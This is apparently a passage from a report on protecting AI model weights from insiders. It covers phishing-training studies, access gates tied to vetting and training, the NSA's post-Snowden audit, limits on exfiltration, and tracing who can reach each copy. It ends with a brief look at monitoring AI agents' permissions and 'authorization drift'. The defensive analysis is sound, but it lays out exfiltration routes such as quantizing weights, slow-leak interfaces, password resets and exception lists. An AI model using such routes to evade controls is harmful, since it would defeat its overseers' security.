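Ho and colleagues analysed ten such emails that UC San Diego Health sent to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. They first looked at the hospital's compulsory annual course, which concentrates on phishing and similar tricks. On average, 84% of staff were up to date with the course when an email arrived. Staff who had taken it more recently were slightly more likely to click, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had no group without any annual training, so it can't show that the course is useless. But it does compare people whose training records were in date with those whose records had lapsed, which is the distinction that the condition "training is current" relies on.

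The hospital also ran a randomised experiment on embedded training, a lesson that appears only when someone clicks on a fake email. Four groups saw different versions of the lesson, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or specific to the email they had fallen for. A fifth group saw an error page instead. On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the fifth group's. The choice of email made a much bigger difference. About 2% of recipients fell for one about resetting an Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

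Interactive lessons gave the most encouraging result. People who had finished at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than people who saw such lessons but finished none. The difference may arise only because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues reply that, if so, people who finished a static lesson should also have done better, and they did not. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish and so may select more conscientious people.

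*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) came closer to testing the completion record. At an American financial technology firm, the researchers randomly assigned 6,023 people to video lectures with a quiz and 6,026 to the same lectures plus interactive exercises. Another 462 got no training until the study was over. The firm tracked and verified completion, and the analysis included only people who had finished. Within three months, each person received one simulated phishing email. The researchers had graded its difficulty on the Phish Scale, a NIST method that considers how many warning signs an email contains and how well it fits the recipient's work.

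The click rate was 10.5% for trained staff and 9.8% for untrained staff. Trained staff reported the email slightly more often, at 9.7% against 8.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Difficulty had a clear effect, with click rates of 7.0% for easy emails and 15.0% for hard ones.

The study's weak point is its untrained group, which had only 462 people because the firm needed nearly everyone trained for compliance. In a group that size, chance alone could move the click rate by almost three points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. Training also seemed to help against hard emails while making people more likely to click on easy ones. That pattern depends on the untrained people who received a hard email, probably fewer than 200, and the researchers treat it cautiously. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025),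 an earlier poster by the same pair and apparently from the same project, put the increase in reporting from interactive training at 37%. In the full study the increase was about 11% and could have been due to chance.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) makes these results less surprising. It reports an experiment in which more than 14,000 employees of a large company each received eight fake phishing emails over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a voluntary training page whenever they fell for one. This half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half, and took dangerous steps such as entering a password 2,730 times, against 2,155. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. The experiment did not cover compulsory training. It also tested short warnings at the top of suspicious emails, which worked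 far better. Employees who saw the warnings clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 for those who saw none.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examines why some people keep clicking on phishing emails, using logs from 17 simulated campaigns covering 19,341 staff at an American university. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and seeing the training page also seems to have raised the chance of another click, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that clearly explained how to report an email, or discussed the emotions and mental shortcuts that phishing exploits, largely removed this effect. These estimates come from statistical adjustment, not a randomised trial. If they are right, an employee's past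 clicks predict her next one better than her training certificate does.

There is also evidence that training helps. Most laboratory studies find a benefit, and their volunteers study the material properly, for 15 minutes in one study. Ho and colleagues review studies at real organisations, in some of which employees fell for fewer fake emails as the training went on. Such a fall is hard to interpret without an untrained group that receives the same emails, because the later emails may have been less convincing. In San Diego, the most effective email caught about 17 times as many people as the least effective. Ho and colleagues also cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. Real incidents matter more than clicks, but organisations that take security seriously may have both good training and other good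 protections, so the training may not explain the difference.

The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that training has a modest effect on phishing when employees pay attention, and that most don't. An assessor can't tell from a completion date whether an employee paid attention.

### From phishing to weights and recruitment

None of these experiments involved people who guard model weights. Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies with very specialised IT workers, such as software engineering firms, and AI developers are companies of this kind.

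The tasks also differ. An employee decides about a phishing email in seconds, in the middle of other work, and she already knows not to open bad links. Moving a copy of the weights is rarer and more deliberate, but a new engineer can't guess which storage systems the company has approved for weights, or whose permission she needs to copy them. Someone has to tell her, and telling her once may be enough. Phishing experiments measure whether training makes people more vigilant, so they probably understate its value for teaching unfamiliar procedures.

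Recruitment by a foreign service takes longer. A friendly stranger asks general questions about work, then offers a fee for a harmless report, and each step seems innocent. The target has more time to think and ask for advice than someone hurrying through a full inbox, so knowing the pattern and whom to call may help a great deal. It may also help very little, because people rarely suspect their friends. Clicks on emails don't measure this effect, and measuring it directly would be difficult because real approaches are rare and the ones people fail to recognise are never counted.

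Training is less effective against an insider who already intends to steal, because he can take the course, pass the quiz and still do it. Its main value in that case is that a trained colleague may notice what he is doing and report it.

One lesson from phishing does carry over, because it depends on arithmetic more than on psychology. Suppose 40 people can reach the weights and each has an independent 10% chance of falling for a particular deceptive message. The chance that at least one of them does so is

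1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 98.5%

If training cuts each person's chance of clicking by 1.7 points, to 8.3%, the chance that at least one person clicks is still 96.9%. Whether a click gives an attacker the weights will depend on the other defences. Ho and colleagues suggest that it may be better to invest in technical measures, such as hardware keys for logging in and password managers that refuse to fill in a password on the wrong site.

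### What AI companies reportedly teach their staff

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's training against espionage in a report that Mint also carried. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had warned employees that competitors and agents of foreign states might offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them. They also described a scenario in which a spy regularly turned up at a San Francisco playground with a child, befriended an OpenAI employee who was there with their own child, and asked about work.

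OpenAI also told employees not to wear the company's logo outside the office and to use privacy screens on public transport. It told them to wipe whiteboards after use, in case a spy service had compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. Employees then got frequent reminders, some of them on Slack, the company's internal chat. Trainers illustrated seduction with the story of a US diplomat in Russia who turned away a blonde woman with champagne. The spies then sent a redheaded woman, and later a young man.

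The report's only detail about Anthropic and Google is that their employees had received similar warnings. The report came out shortly after prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio in a company conference room.

The playground scenario is good teaching material because it is specific, easy to remember, and covers the recruitment methods that cleared contractors must also teach their staff. But the report gives no completion rates for any of the three companies and mentions no tests. It does not specify whether people who can reach the weights get more training than other staff, or whether anyone loses access for missing it. It also does not describe how an employee should report a recruitment approach, which the contractor rules require companies to teach. The companies may do all of these things, but an outsider can conclude from the report only that some employees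 heard the warnings.

### Stronger evidence and its cost

Quizzes are the cheapest improvement. They suit facts that people must know exactly, such as which storage systems may hold weights or which number to call about a suspicious approach. A useful quiz draws its questions from a large pool and comes without notice some months after the course, so that people can't pass on the answers or rely on short-term memory. But a quiz tests only knowledge. The people in Rozema and Davis's lecture group also took a quiz, and they clicked on phishing links as often as people who had never taken the course.

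A live exercise tests what people do when they don't know it is an exercise. The employer might send a message in the name of a senior colleague who urgently needs a copy of the weights, or have a fictitious recruiter offer an engineer a paid "consultation", and then count how many people refuse and report the approach. The score depends on how hard the exercise is. Rozema and Davis point out that an organisation with a target click rate of 2% could reach it by sending easily spotted emails that look nothing like a serious attack. An assessor should therefore ask to see the messages as well as the results.

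Small teams make the results harder to interpret. If all 40 people with access pass one exercise, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the exercise would narrow the range, but it has drawbacks. Ho and colleagues cite studies that found stress, financial costs and fatigue from too many warnings, although other studies found that employees welcomed the practice. Ethics also limits what an exercise can include. Rozema and Davis left out distressing subjects such as family emergencies, and few employers could justify sending an actor to befriend an employee's child at a playground.

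In an observed drill, the employee knows she is being tested and an assessor watches her carry out the procedure. For example, a manager might order her to copy a dummy file to an outside machine and give a reason why there is no time for the usual approval. The assessor checks whether she refuses, finds the second authorised person and reports the request. American nuclear reactor operators have to pass an operating test of this general kind every year, in addition to written exams. A drill shows that someone can follow the procedure, but she may be less careful when no one is watching. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* expresses moderate confidence that such exercises improve short-term performance, but only limited confidence that they have lasting effects.

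Drills are more expensive than quizzes because they take skilled people's time. A two-hour drill with one observer per person takes 160 working hours for a team of 40, a small expense next to the cost of training a leading model. The same drill would take 40,000 hours for a workforce of 10,000. Drills are therefore practical mainly for organisations that have kept their access lists short.

System logs can provide evidence of everyday behaviour with little extra work. They may show how often people paste passwords into chat, copy weights to unapproved storage or ask for more access than they need. To test whether training affects this behaviour, an organisation could schedule staff for their annual refresher in random order over the year and compare those who have just taken it with those still waiting. Everyone would still get the initial briefing before access, and nobody's refresher would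 need to be late.

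## Making access depend on vetting and training

Vetting and training records protect the weights only if access depends on them. The Pentagon usually ties accounts on its networks to these records through a form that several officials sign. A company can use software that checks for each record and refuses access if one is missing.

### A request on a classified network

A new analyst at a Pentagon office who needs an account on a classified network fills in DD Form 2875, the System Authorization Access Request, which the Pentagon also uses for unclassified systems. According to the Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*, the form records the information officials need to confirm that people requesting access are trustworthy.

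A person requesting access signed the 2009 edition of the Department of Defense's *DD Form 2875* under the sentence "I have completed Annual Information Awareness Training" and wrote in a date. Later editions have a similar line. The person's supervisor explains why they need access and certifies that they do. A security manager then enters the type of investigation the person passed and their clearance level, which the manager can look up in DISS, the Pentagon's clearance database.

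Before she sees anything classified, she must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, in front of a witness. This contract with the government normally binds her for life. Her signature proves that she accepted the duty of secrecy, which helps the government if it later takes her to court, but it is not evidence that she will keep her word.

Some information is also in a compartment, which has its own list of approved people. For a person to join the list, someone has to nominate her, and an official responsible for the compartment has to agree that she needs access. A security officer then briefs her on what the compartment protects and how to handle it, and she signs a further agreement. After that, an administrator can set up her account with the permissions that the officials approved. When she no longer needs access, an officer debriefs her and takes her off the list.

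Some of these entries have much better evidence behind them than others.

| Entry | Who supplies it | Checked or asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The user | Checked, if she signs digitally with her government ID card and its PIN |
| Training date | The user | Asserted, unless someone looks up the course record or asks for the certificate |
| Need for access | The supervisor | Asserted, because it is his opinion and no database contains the answer |
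| Investigation and clearance | The security manager | Checked, if he looks them up in DISS |
| Nondisclosure agreement | The user and a witness | Checked, if the officer finds the signed copy or its date in the central record |
| Compartment briefing | The briefing officer | Checked, if someone consults the compartment's own list |
| Permissions on the account | The administrator | Asserted, until someone looks at what the account can open |

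Local practice can move an entry from one group to the other. The *DD Form 2875 System Authorization Access Request (SAAR) Instructions* (2013) from Tripler Army Medical Center in Hawaii required users to send the training certificate with the form. Staff checked that the package was complete and contained a justification, then passed it to the security office, which validated the applicant's background investigation or started one. A certificate is better evidence than a handwritten date, though anyone with editing software can alter one. Looking up the course record in the training system would be better still, and would take a clerk about a minute.

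DCSA's *NCCS SAAR Process JobAid* (2025) explains how to request access to one of the agency's own applications. Officials use one form both to grant the permissions and to validate the background investigation. If the security manager copies the wrong clearance level onto the form, the officials who sign later have no reason to notice, and the access decision can be based on the error.

Pentagon reviewers later inspect a sample of the forms. Under the checklist in STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2026), they compare the investigation and clearance that the system requires with those of the person who requested access. They also note what training the site requires before granting access. If the form is accurate, the comparison would reveal that someone with only a Secret clearance had been given an account on a Top Secret system. To find a false entry, the reviewers would have to check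 the form against DISS.

### Keeping the account after the training lapses

The form covers the analyst's training only as of the day of the request. A year later that training may be out of date, and somebody has to decide whether her account stays open.

STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance/Cybersecurity Training for System Users* (2026) sets a pass mark for security training. Every new user must have had the initial briefing, at least 95% of employees must have done the annual training, and the site must have documented all of it. The 5% allowance is for people on long leave or temporary duty elsewhere. But a site with 1,000 users could still pass if 50 people at their desks had overdue training and working accounts. A better standard would allow no working accounts for people whose training is overdue. The site could suspend the account of anyone on long leave until they came back and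 took the course.

Pentagon policy requires everyone with network access to complete the training to keep that access, according to an audit quoted by Task & Purpose. In that audit, published in 2020, GAO examined 16 parts of the Defense Department. Six, including the Air Force, the Navy and the Marine Corps, had no information on which users had failed to complete the training. Eight had no information on users who had lost their access for missing it. The Army could not say how many of its users had taken the course in fiscal 2018.

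The department objected that collecting data on who had been locked out would be too burdensome, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO, DOD Spar Over Cyber Hygiene Findings*. The objection is understandable if hundreds of local administrators close accounts by hand, but if software closed them, its logs would already contain the number. The audit does not show that untrained people kept their access, because a base may have cut them off promptly without telling headquarters. But eight of the 16 could not show that the rule had ever locked anyone out, so an outsider had no evidence that they enforced it.

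Records can show that everyone completed their training even when the course left out required material. The US Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Cybersecurity of DoD Classified Mobile Devices* (2024) found that user training programmes or user agreements for phones and tablets that handle classified information omitted some of the required content. It also found that inventory records for the devices were incomplete or inaccurate.

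### The same request at a company

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer needs to read the weights to find a fault. The personnel database records whether she still works there and on which team. The vetting file records whether her background check is complete, and the training system records when she last took the course. Her need for access is documented in a request for a particular task, which the manager responsible for the weights has approved with an end date.

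The company's identity system, the software that manages accounts and what they can open, can collect all four records and apply a rule. RAND includes enforcing security policies through code, instead of relying on people to comply, among its measures against insiders. The rule could look like this:

```
request_weights_access(person):

    records = [ employment(person), vetting(person),
                training(person), need(person) ]

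    for each record in records:
        if record is missing:            refuse
        if record is not in good order:  refuse
        if record has expired:           refuse

    grant the role "read weights" until the earlier of
        8 hours from now
        the first expiry date among the records
```

The engineer gets a role, or set of permissions, that expires automatically. If she requests it at 10 a.m. and her training expires at 2 p.m., her access lasts four hours. If the training system has no record of her, she gets no access, even if she took the course. She will complain, and somebody will correct the record. With a paper form, the same missing record might go unnoticed for years.

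If a recruiter can mark a background check "complete" by ticking a box, the identity system will treat it as complete even if it isn't. The system should take the vetting status from the vendor's report and the training date from the training system, and neither the engineer nor her manager should be able to enter them by hand.

### Stale data

The identity system usually works from copies of the records, and copies get old. Suppose the company decides on Friday at 6 p.m. to suspend an engineer's vetting after a worrying report. Nobody enters the decision until Monday at 9 a.m. The identity system fetches new data every night at 2 a.m., so it learns of the suspension on Tuesday. A role that it granted just before then lasts until nearly 10 a.m. The longest he could keep his access is

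63 hours to enter the decision + 17 hours until the next update + 8 hours of the role = 88 hours

Shortening the role from eight hours to one would still leave 81 hours. It would help the company far more to have someone on call who can enter a suspension at the weekend and end the engineer's open sessions.

A broken feed is worse than a slow one. If the link to the training system fails, the damage is limited, because each copied record carries an expiry date and the engineers will be locked out one by one as their dates pass. A suspension or a resignation has no such date. The identity system has to receive the news, and until it does, the old record still shows a trusted employee in good standing. The company can deal with this by adding a line to the loop:

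```
        if our copy is more than 24 hours old:  refuse
```

With this line, a broken feed locks everybody out within a day, and somebody will repair it quickly. Somebody may also delete the line.

### Emergency exceptions

An expensive training run may fail overnight when the only available engineer who can fix it has lost access because her security training lapsed. Many organisations keep an emergency account for such cases, and this can be reasonable. Two people should have to open the account together, and it should close after a few hours. Opening it should also set off an alarm, so that someone else asks them the next morning what they did with it.

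Exceptions cause trouble when they outlive the emergency. An engineer who has needed one three times asks for a permanent one, which saves everybody time. Before long the program has a new line above all the checks:

```
    if person is on the exceptions list:  grant the role
```

For anyone on this list, the training requirement is again only a policy that the system does not enforce. An assessor who tests the gate with an ordinary account will still be correctly refused, so they should also ask for the list, the date and reason for each entry, and the share of last quarter's access that came through it. If a third of all access came through the emergency account, the company is relying mostly on trust to ensure that people are trained.

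RAND insists that nobody should be able to push a change through without approval, using a feature such as "force submit". Its strictest security level, meant to withstand the most capable states, has no alternative way in and no means of recovering a lost key. Engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a running product, so a company would have to accept longer breakdowns. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet fully achieve this level.

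### A second person and a time limit

Two-person control guards against an engineer who meets every condition for access but intends to steal the weights. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. Copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre, would need approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Each approval would cover a fixed number of copies.

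RAND also recommends that nobody have permanent access. Time limits help most against an outsider who has stolen an employee's login. If 40 engineers each need the weights for four hours a week and have access only during those hours, on average about one has access at any given moment (40 × 4 ÷ 168 ≈ 0.95). A thief could use any of the 40 accounts at any time if access were permanent, but with temporary access he would usually have to request it in an engineer's name, and the approver might call her to check. A disloyal engineer can make the same request with a plausible reason, but she has to persuade a colleague and leaves a record.

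How much a colleague's approval protects the weights depends on whether he understands the request and feels free to refuse it. Someone who receives 30 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. The control also fails if one person can log in as both requester and approver, or if an administrator can edit the rule that requires the second approval. An assessor can test some of this by asking an engineer to approve her own request, or to submit one through an approver whose training has lapsed. He can also send a request with an obviously inadequate reason and see whether anyone objects.

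### What the NSA promised after Snowden

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, has tried these measures on a large scale. Between August 2012 and May 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. In June 2013 the agency began 40 security measures, called Secure-the-Net, which it aimed to finish by June 2015. In June 2015 it told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

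Congress asked for an independent check, and the DoD Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 measures, chosen because the auditors considered them higher-risk. The seven mainly concerned privileged users, such as system administrators, who have more access than ordinary work requires. The programme also covered data transfer agents, who may move data on removable media such as USB drives. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who says Snowden had both kinds of access.

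| What the NSA promised | What the auditors concluded |
|---|---|
| A new model for system administration, with tiers of access | Effective |
| A count of system administrators, and removal of access from those who did not need it | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| An extra authentication step for system administrators | Partly done; not extended to all high-risk users |
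| Technology to oversee what privileged users do | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effective |

The auditors visited four sites and found consistent procedures for authorising people to enter the data centres. At three of the sites, however, they saw unlocked server racks, so someone authorised to enter could reach equipment that should have been behind another lock.

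The NSA could not show that it had reduced the number of privileged users, because it had not known how many there were. It had kept the count in a spreadsheet, which it no longer had by the time of the audit. In the summer of 2013 it withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply with a justification, which several of them confirmed to the auditors. The NSA then reported a reduction, but the number rose steadily afterward.

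The agency also had no reliable count of its data transfer agents, because the list had become corrupted in the months before the leak. It had only an estimate, which its own officials called unsubstantiated. In January 2014 it required everyone who wanted the role to apply. Fewer people applied than it had estimated, and the agency counted the difference as a reduction and considered the task complete. The number of approved agents grew over the following year.

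The NSA agreed with all the recommendations and called its progress "a good news story". It argued that no plan can eliminate every threat and that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent. It also asked the DoD Inspector General to change a sentence that described it as more concerned with acting than with assessing specific risks. The Inspector General accepted that insider risk cannot be eliminated and that the agency had been reacting to a crisis, but refused to change the report. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, almost three years after it started.

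Techdirt's *Oversight Report Shows NSA Failed To Secure Its Systems* treated the agency's reply as spin. I wouldn't go that far, nor would I fully defend the agency, but making people reapply for access was worthwhile because they at least had to give a reason.

 The weakness in its case is that it had reported reductions without figures to support them.

The problem with two-person access lasted much longer than the programme. According to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018), the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had still not properly implemented it for data centres and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) and Burgess (2022), in *NSA OIG report card to Congress highlights insider threat program issues*, reported the same shortcoming. The inspector general may have been repeating an open recommendation each time without inspecting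 the rooms again, but nearly nine years after the leak, the agency had still not done enough to close that recommendation.

### How many people should have access

The NSA's difficulty in cutting numbers bears on the dispute that RAND recorded among its experts, some of whom wanted the number of people authorised to reach model weights cut to the low tens. The argument for a short list is partly arithmetic. Suppose each authorised person has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, on purpose or by mistake. This figure is invented, and the calculation treats people as independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then

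- 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10% with 20 people
- 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39% with 100 people
- 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99% with 1,000 people.

A short list also makes interviews and log reviews cheaper.

Other experts thought such a cut might be unworkable, and staffing is one reason it might be. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Two-person control raises that to at least nine people, before allowing for holidays and illness. Two such posts would fill nearly all of a list of 20, leaving almost no room for researchers. If the list is too short for the work, people will ask for exceptions.

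RAND's own proposal for resisting insiders sets a different limit on the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. The limit for copying, the most dangerous kind of access, roughly matches the low tens that some experts wanted, while the higher limits would let many more people continue their research.

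### Letting people use the weights without copying them

These limits depend on restricted interfaces to the weights, for which RAND describes several designs.

One way to protect the weights is to let researchers use them only through functions that the security team has reviewed. A researcher could send data through the model and get the results of its last layer, or send back the corrections used in further training, without seeing the weights. Reviewing these functions is difficult because a function that looks harmless can expose the whole model. If a function returns a single weight, an engineer can call it billions of times and collect them all.

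Another design lets researchers run any code on a server that releases data very slowly. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. A thief could shrink a one-terabyte model to about 250 gigabytes by storing each weight less precisely, in 4 bits instead of 16, but extracting that copy at this rate would still take about 71 years.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly allowance of one gigabyte, with a cap of, for example, 50 accounts. One researcher would need almost 21 years to take the 4-bit copy, but 50 accounts together could take it in five months, so an attacker who controlled many of them could succeed. The allowances would add up to 600 gigabytes a year, far above the 1% of the model's size that RAND gives elsewhere as an example of a total limit. A developer therefore needs a limit for the whole server as well as one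 for each person.

Engineers whose work needs complete freedom can use an isolated room, where they can run anything and see any output. The computers there have no outside connections, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. Such rooms are expensive and hard to provide for many people, and their security depends on guards finding every hidden device.

Restricted interfaces suit weights because a developer can keep the weights in a few places. Research ideas are harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the techniques behind a model are also in documents, conversations and people's heads, so protecting them means restricting much more of employees' daily work. An engineer who can't copy the weights may still be able to explain to a competitor how to train a similar model.

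The interfaces also hinder the people who study models most closely. RAND notes that many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally), require full access to the weights. A developer that adopts restricted interfaces has to rebuild these tools, move the work to an isolated room, or grant the researchers an exception.

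## Checking who can in fact reach the weights

An access gate controls only the requests that go through it. An engineer who asks for the weights in the normal way may have to pass every check, while a storage administrator can open the same files without asking anyone. Checking that only vetted and trained people can reach the weights requires tracing every route to them and comparing the accounts with access against the approved list.

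### How the list goes out of date

A company can start with an accurate list and have an inaccurate one a few months later, even if nobody breaks a rule.

Groups often give access to people who are not on the approved list. Most systems give permissions to groups of accounts, and one group can contain another. Suppose the group that may read the weights contains the "training infrastructure" group, whose ten members all need access. A year later, their manager adds 15 network engineers to the infrastructure group so that they can see its dashboards. The engineers inherit the right to read the weights, and both they and the person who keeps the approved list may be unaware of it.

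Administrators are easy to overlook because they don't use the weights in their work, but some can read any file on the storage system and others can reset the password of someone who has access.

Staff can also accumulate access by changing jobs. When an engineer moves to a new team, her new manager requests the access she needs there, but nobody has a reason to ask for her old access to be removed. Her old team may even want her to keep it for a few weeks so that she can help her successor. After three moves, she could have the permissions of four jobs. The growth in access that Martin and Mercer describe among insiders can therefore happen among honest staff too.

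When an employee resigns, the personnel department usually tells the IT department, which closes her main account. But she may have created access keys, the long codes that programs use instead of passwords, and some systems keep accepting these after the account closes. She may also remember a shared password. The personnel department may not hear when a contractor leaves, because another firm employs him. Often only the manager who hired him knows that his work has ended.

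### Finding every copy

The weights themselves spread too. RAND warns that researchers may copy them to a separate server to use them, which leaves untracked copies on the internal network. Each copy has its own permissions. If Aᵢ is everyone who can reach copy number i, then the set A of everyone with effective access is

A = A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ

A new copy can only add people to A. So a perfect check of the main storage system proves little if last year's copy is still on a research server that 300 people can log in to.

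RAND lets a company protect against ordinary criminals by either preventing unapproved copies of the weights or regularly searching for them. For insiders, it recommends keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places where researchers can't simply make another copy. Prevention is also easier to verify. An assessor can try to make a copy and see whether the system blocks it, whereas a search may find nothing because it didn't cover the place where a copy is stored.

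A search should cover at least

- the main storage system and the versions saved at intervals during training
- the servers that run the model for customers and for staff
- backups, including the automatic ones that a cloud provider makes
- research servers and any machine with enough disk space
- fine-tuned versions, which are usually about as valuable to a thief as the original.

File size helps identify copies of the weights because few other files are as large. But engineers often split the weights into many files, and a 4-bit copy is much smaller than the original. Software can also compare each file's digital fingerprint with that of the known weights, but this finds only exact copies because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A third method is to use the main storage system's logs to list every account that has read a large part of the weights, then find out where the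 data went. This works for copies in any format, if the logs go back far enough.

The company can test its search by having an employee hide a few dummy files of the right size and type. If the search misses any of them, it has probably missed real copies too.

### Tracing the routes

The next step is to work out who can reach each copy. The permissions on the file are only a starting point, because people can get those permissions indirectly. A good way to find them is to draw every account, group, permission and copy as a point, and to draw an arrow from one point to another wherever the first gives control of the second. Everyone with an unbroken path of arrows to a copy has effective access. One path might look like this:

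```
help-desk clerk
  -> can reset the password of a backup administrator
       -> who can restore any backup to any machine
            -> including last month's backup of the weights
```

A clerk who can reset passwords may have access to the weights without knowing it, even though he belongs to no group with "weights" in its name. If a reset needs a second person's approval, he can't reach the weights alone, and the company could reasonably leave him out of its count. A sensible rule is to count everyone who could reach a copy without another person's help. The company should write down whichever rule it uses, because otherwise two assessors could count the same system and get different totals.

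RAND recommends tracking what each person, device, service, role and process can access, and frequently removing permissions that are no longer needed. Cloud companies and others sell software that automates much of this. It normally covers only the accounts on one or more cloud systems, so someone still has to list the people who can enter the machine room and any cloud provider staff who have access.

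Access logs provide a check on the map of who can reach the weights. Even RAND's most basic security level includes a record of which account accessed the weights and when, and the next level stores these records where nobody can edit them. If an account appears in the log but has no path on the map, the map is incomplete. An account that has never used its path still has access, so it should stay on the map even if it doesn't appear in the log.

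### An invented example

In an invented example, a company has approved 200 people for access to its weights. Its security team traces every route to the weights and finds 230 identities (accounts that a person or program can use) with effective access. Only 188 of them match someone on the approved list.

The other 12 approved people have no access. This doesn't make the claim false, but the company should ask whether they still need approval, because an administrator may switch on an account for anyone on the list. The 42 identities that have access without approval are a bigger problem. The security team compares all 230 with the personnel, vetting and training records and sorts them as follows.

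| Identities with access | Number | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, with every record in order | 175 | Leave their access as it is |
| Approved, but with lapsed training | 9 | Suspend access until they finish the course |
| Approved, but with vetting that nobody can confirm | 4 | Suspend access and ask the vendor for the original report |
| Administrators nobody approved | 20 | Vet, train and approve those who must have access, and remove it from the rest |
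| Service accounts, which programs use | 14 | Find an owner for each one and close those without a purpose |
| People who have left or changed jobs | 5 | Remove access at once and check whether they have used it |
| Contractors nobody approved | 3 | Remove access unless someone can confirm vetting, training and need |
| Total | 230 | |

Before this exercise, the company's dashboard showed that 179 of 188 people, or 95%, had current training. That figure is correct, but it leaves out the 42 unapproved identities. Because it covers only training, it also doesn't reflect the four approved people whose vetting nobody can confirm. When these are included, 175 of 230, or 76%, meet every condition, and there are 55 exceptions instead of nine.

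The dashboard probably got its total of 188 by comparing the approved list with the list of accounts and counting only the names on both. That leaves out accounts that match nobody on the approved list, which are the ones an assessor most needs to see. The comparison should start from the 230 accounts and keep every account, including those without a match. It should also use employee numbers instead of names, because names change and two people can have the same name.

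The accounts outside the 76% are not necessarily dangerous. Many of the 20 administrators may have passed the same vetting and training as the researchers, and the company never considered whether they should have access. One contractor whom nobody can identify may deserve more concern than nine engineers who are a week late with a course. A list of exceptions, each with a reason and a deadline, is therefore more useful than a percentage. Even at 99%, the claim would be false, because it allows no exceptions and two or three would remain.

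Even 230 may be too low for the number of people. One administrator might have two accounts, which would lower the count, but 30 engineers might know the password to one service account, which would raise it far more.

### Removing access and testing the removal

Some jobs seem to require access to the weights but don't. The storage administrators in the example have to keep the disks working, but they don't have to read what is on them. If the company encrypts the weights and a separate team controls the keys, the administrators can move and repair the files without being able to use them. This works only if nobody belongs to both teams and no administrator can reset a key manager's password. The company then has fewer administrators to vet, train and approve.

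When someone leaves, the company has to close her main account, cancel her access keys, end any open sessions, and change every shared password she knew. It should then check the logs for anything she did after leaving.

A closed IT request to remove someone's access shows only that somebody reported the job as done. To verify the removal, a tester should try each of the person's old keys and sessions on a dummy file with the same permissions as the weights. The team should also retrace every route to the weights, because someone removed from one group may still have access through another. For example, an employee who changes roles could lose his membership of the research group but keep his access through the infrastructure group, to which he was added for reasons nobody remembers.

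For everyone who left in the past year, the company can also compare the last day of work with the day their last key stopped working. An outside auditor might check only a sample, but a company with only 230 identities can check every leaver. If most lost access the same evening and one kept it for five months, the company should find out why that person's access lasted so long and what finally ended it. He may have been a contractor whose manager was on leave, for example.

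A reconciliation is accurate only on the day the company does it. Software can repeat most of the comparison every night and send the differences to a person, who then reviews a handful of new exceptions instead of 230 names.

### Accounts that belong to programs

A service account is an account used by a program, such as one that makes backups. A program can't be vetted or trained, so a person has to own the account and answer for it. The owner should meet all the conditions for access to the weights, and should be able to explain what the account is for and why it needs each permission. If the owner leaves, the company should appoint another or close the account. Anyone who can read the account's password or change the program has the same access as the program, so these people belong in A too.

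AI agents raise the same problem, and they can do much more than a backup program. An agent often works with the permissions of the employee who started it, and the logs may then contain only her name. If the agent has a separate account with fewer permissions than hers, security staff can see what it did and stop it without stopping her. Pistillo and colleagues recommend defining in advance which behaviour disqualifies an AI model from access.

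An agent can change after someone approves it, for example when it gets a new model or new tools. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) calls this "authorization drift" and describes it formally, but does not measure how often it happens. A cautious company would make the owner approve the agent again after any large change.

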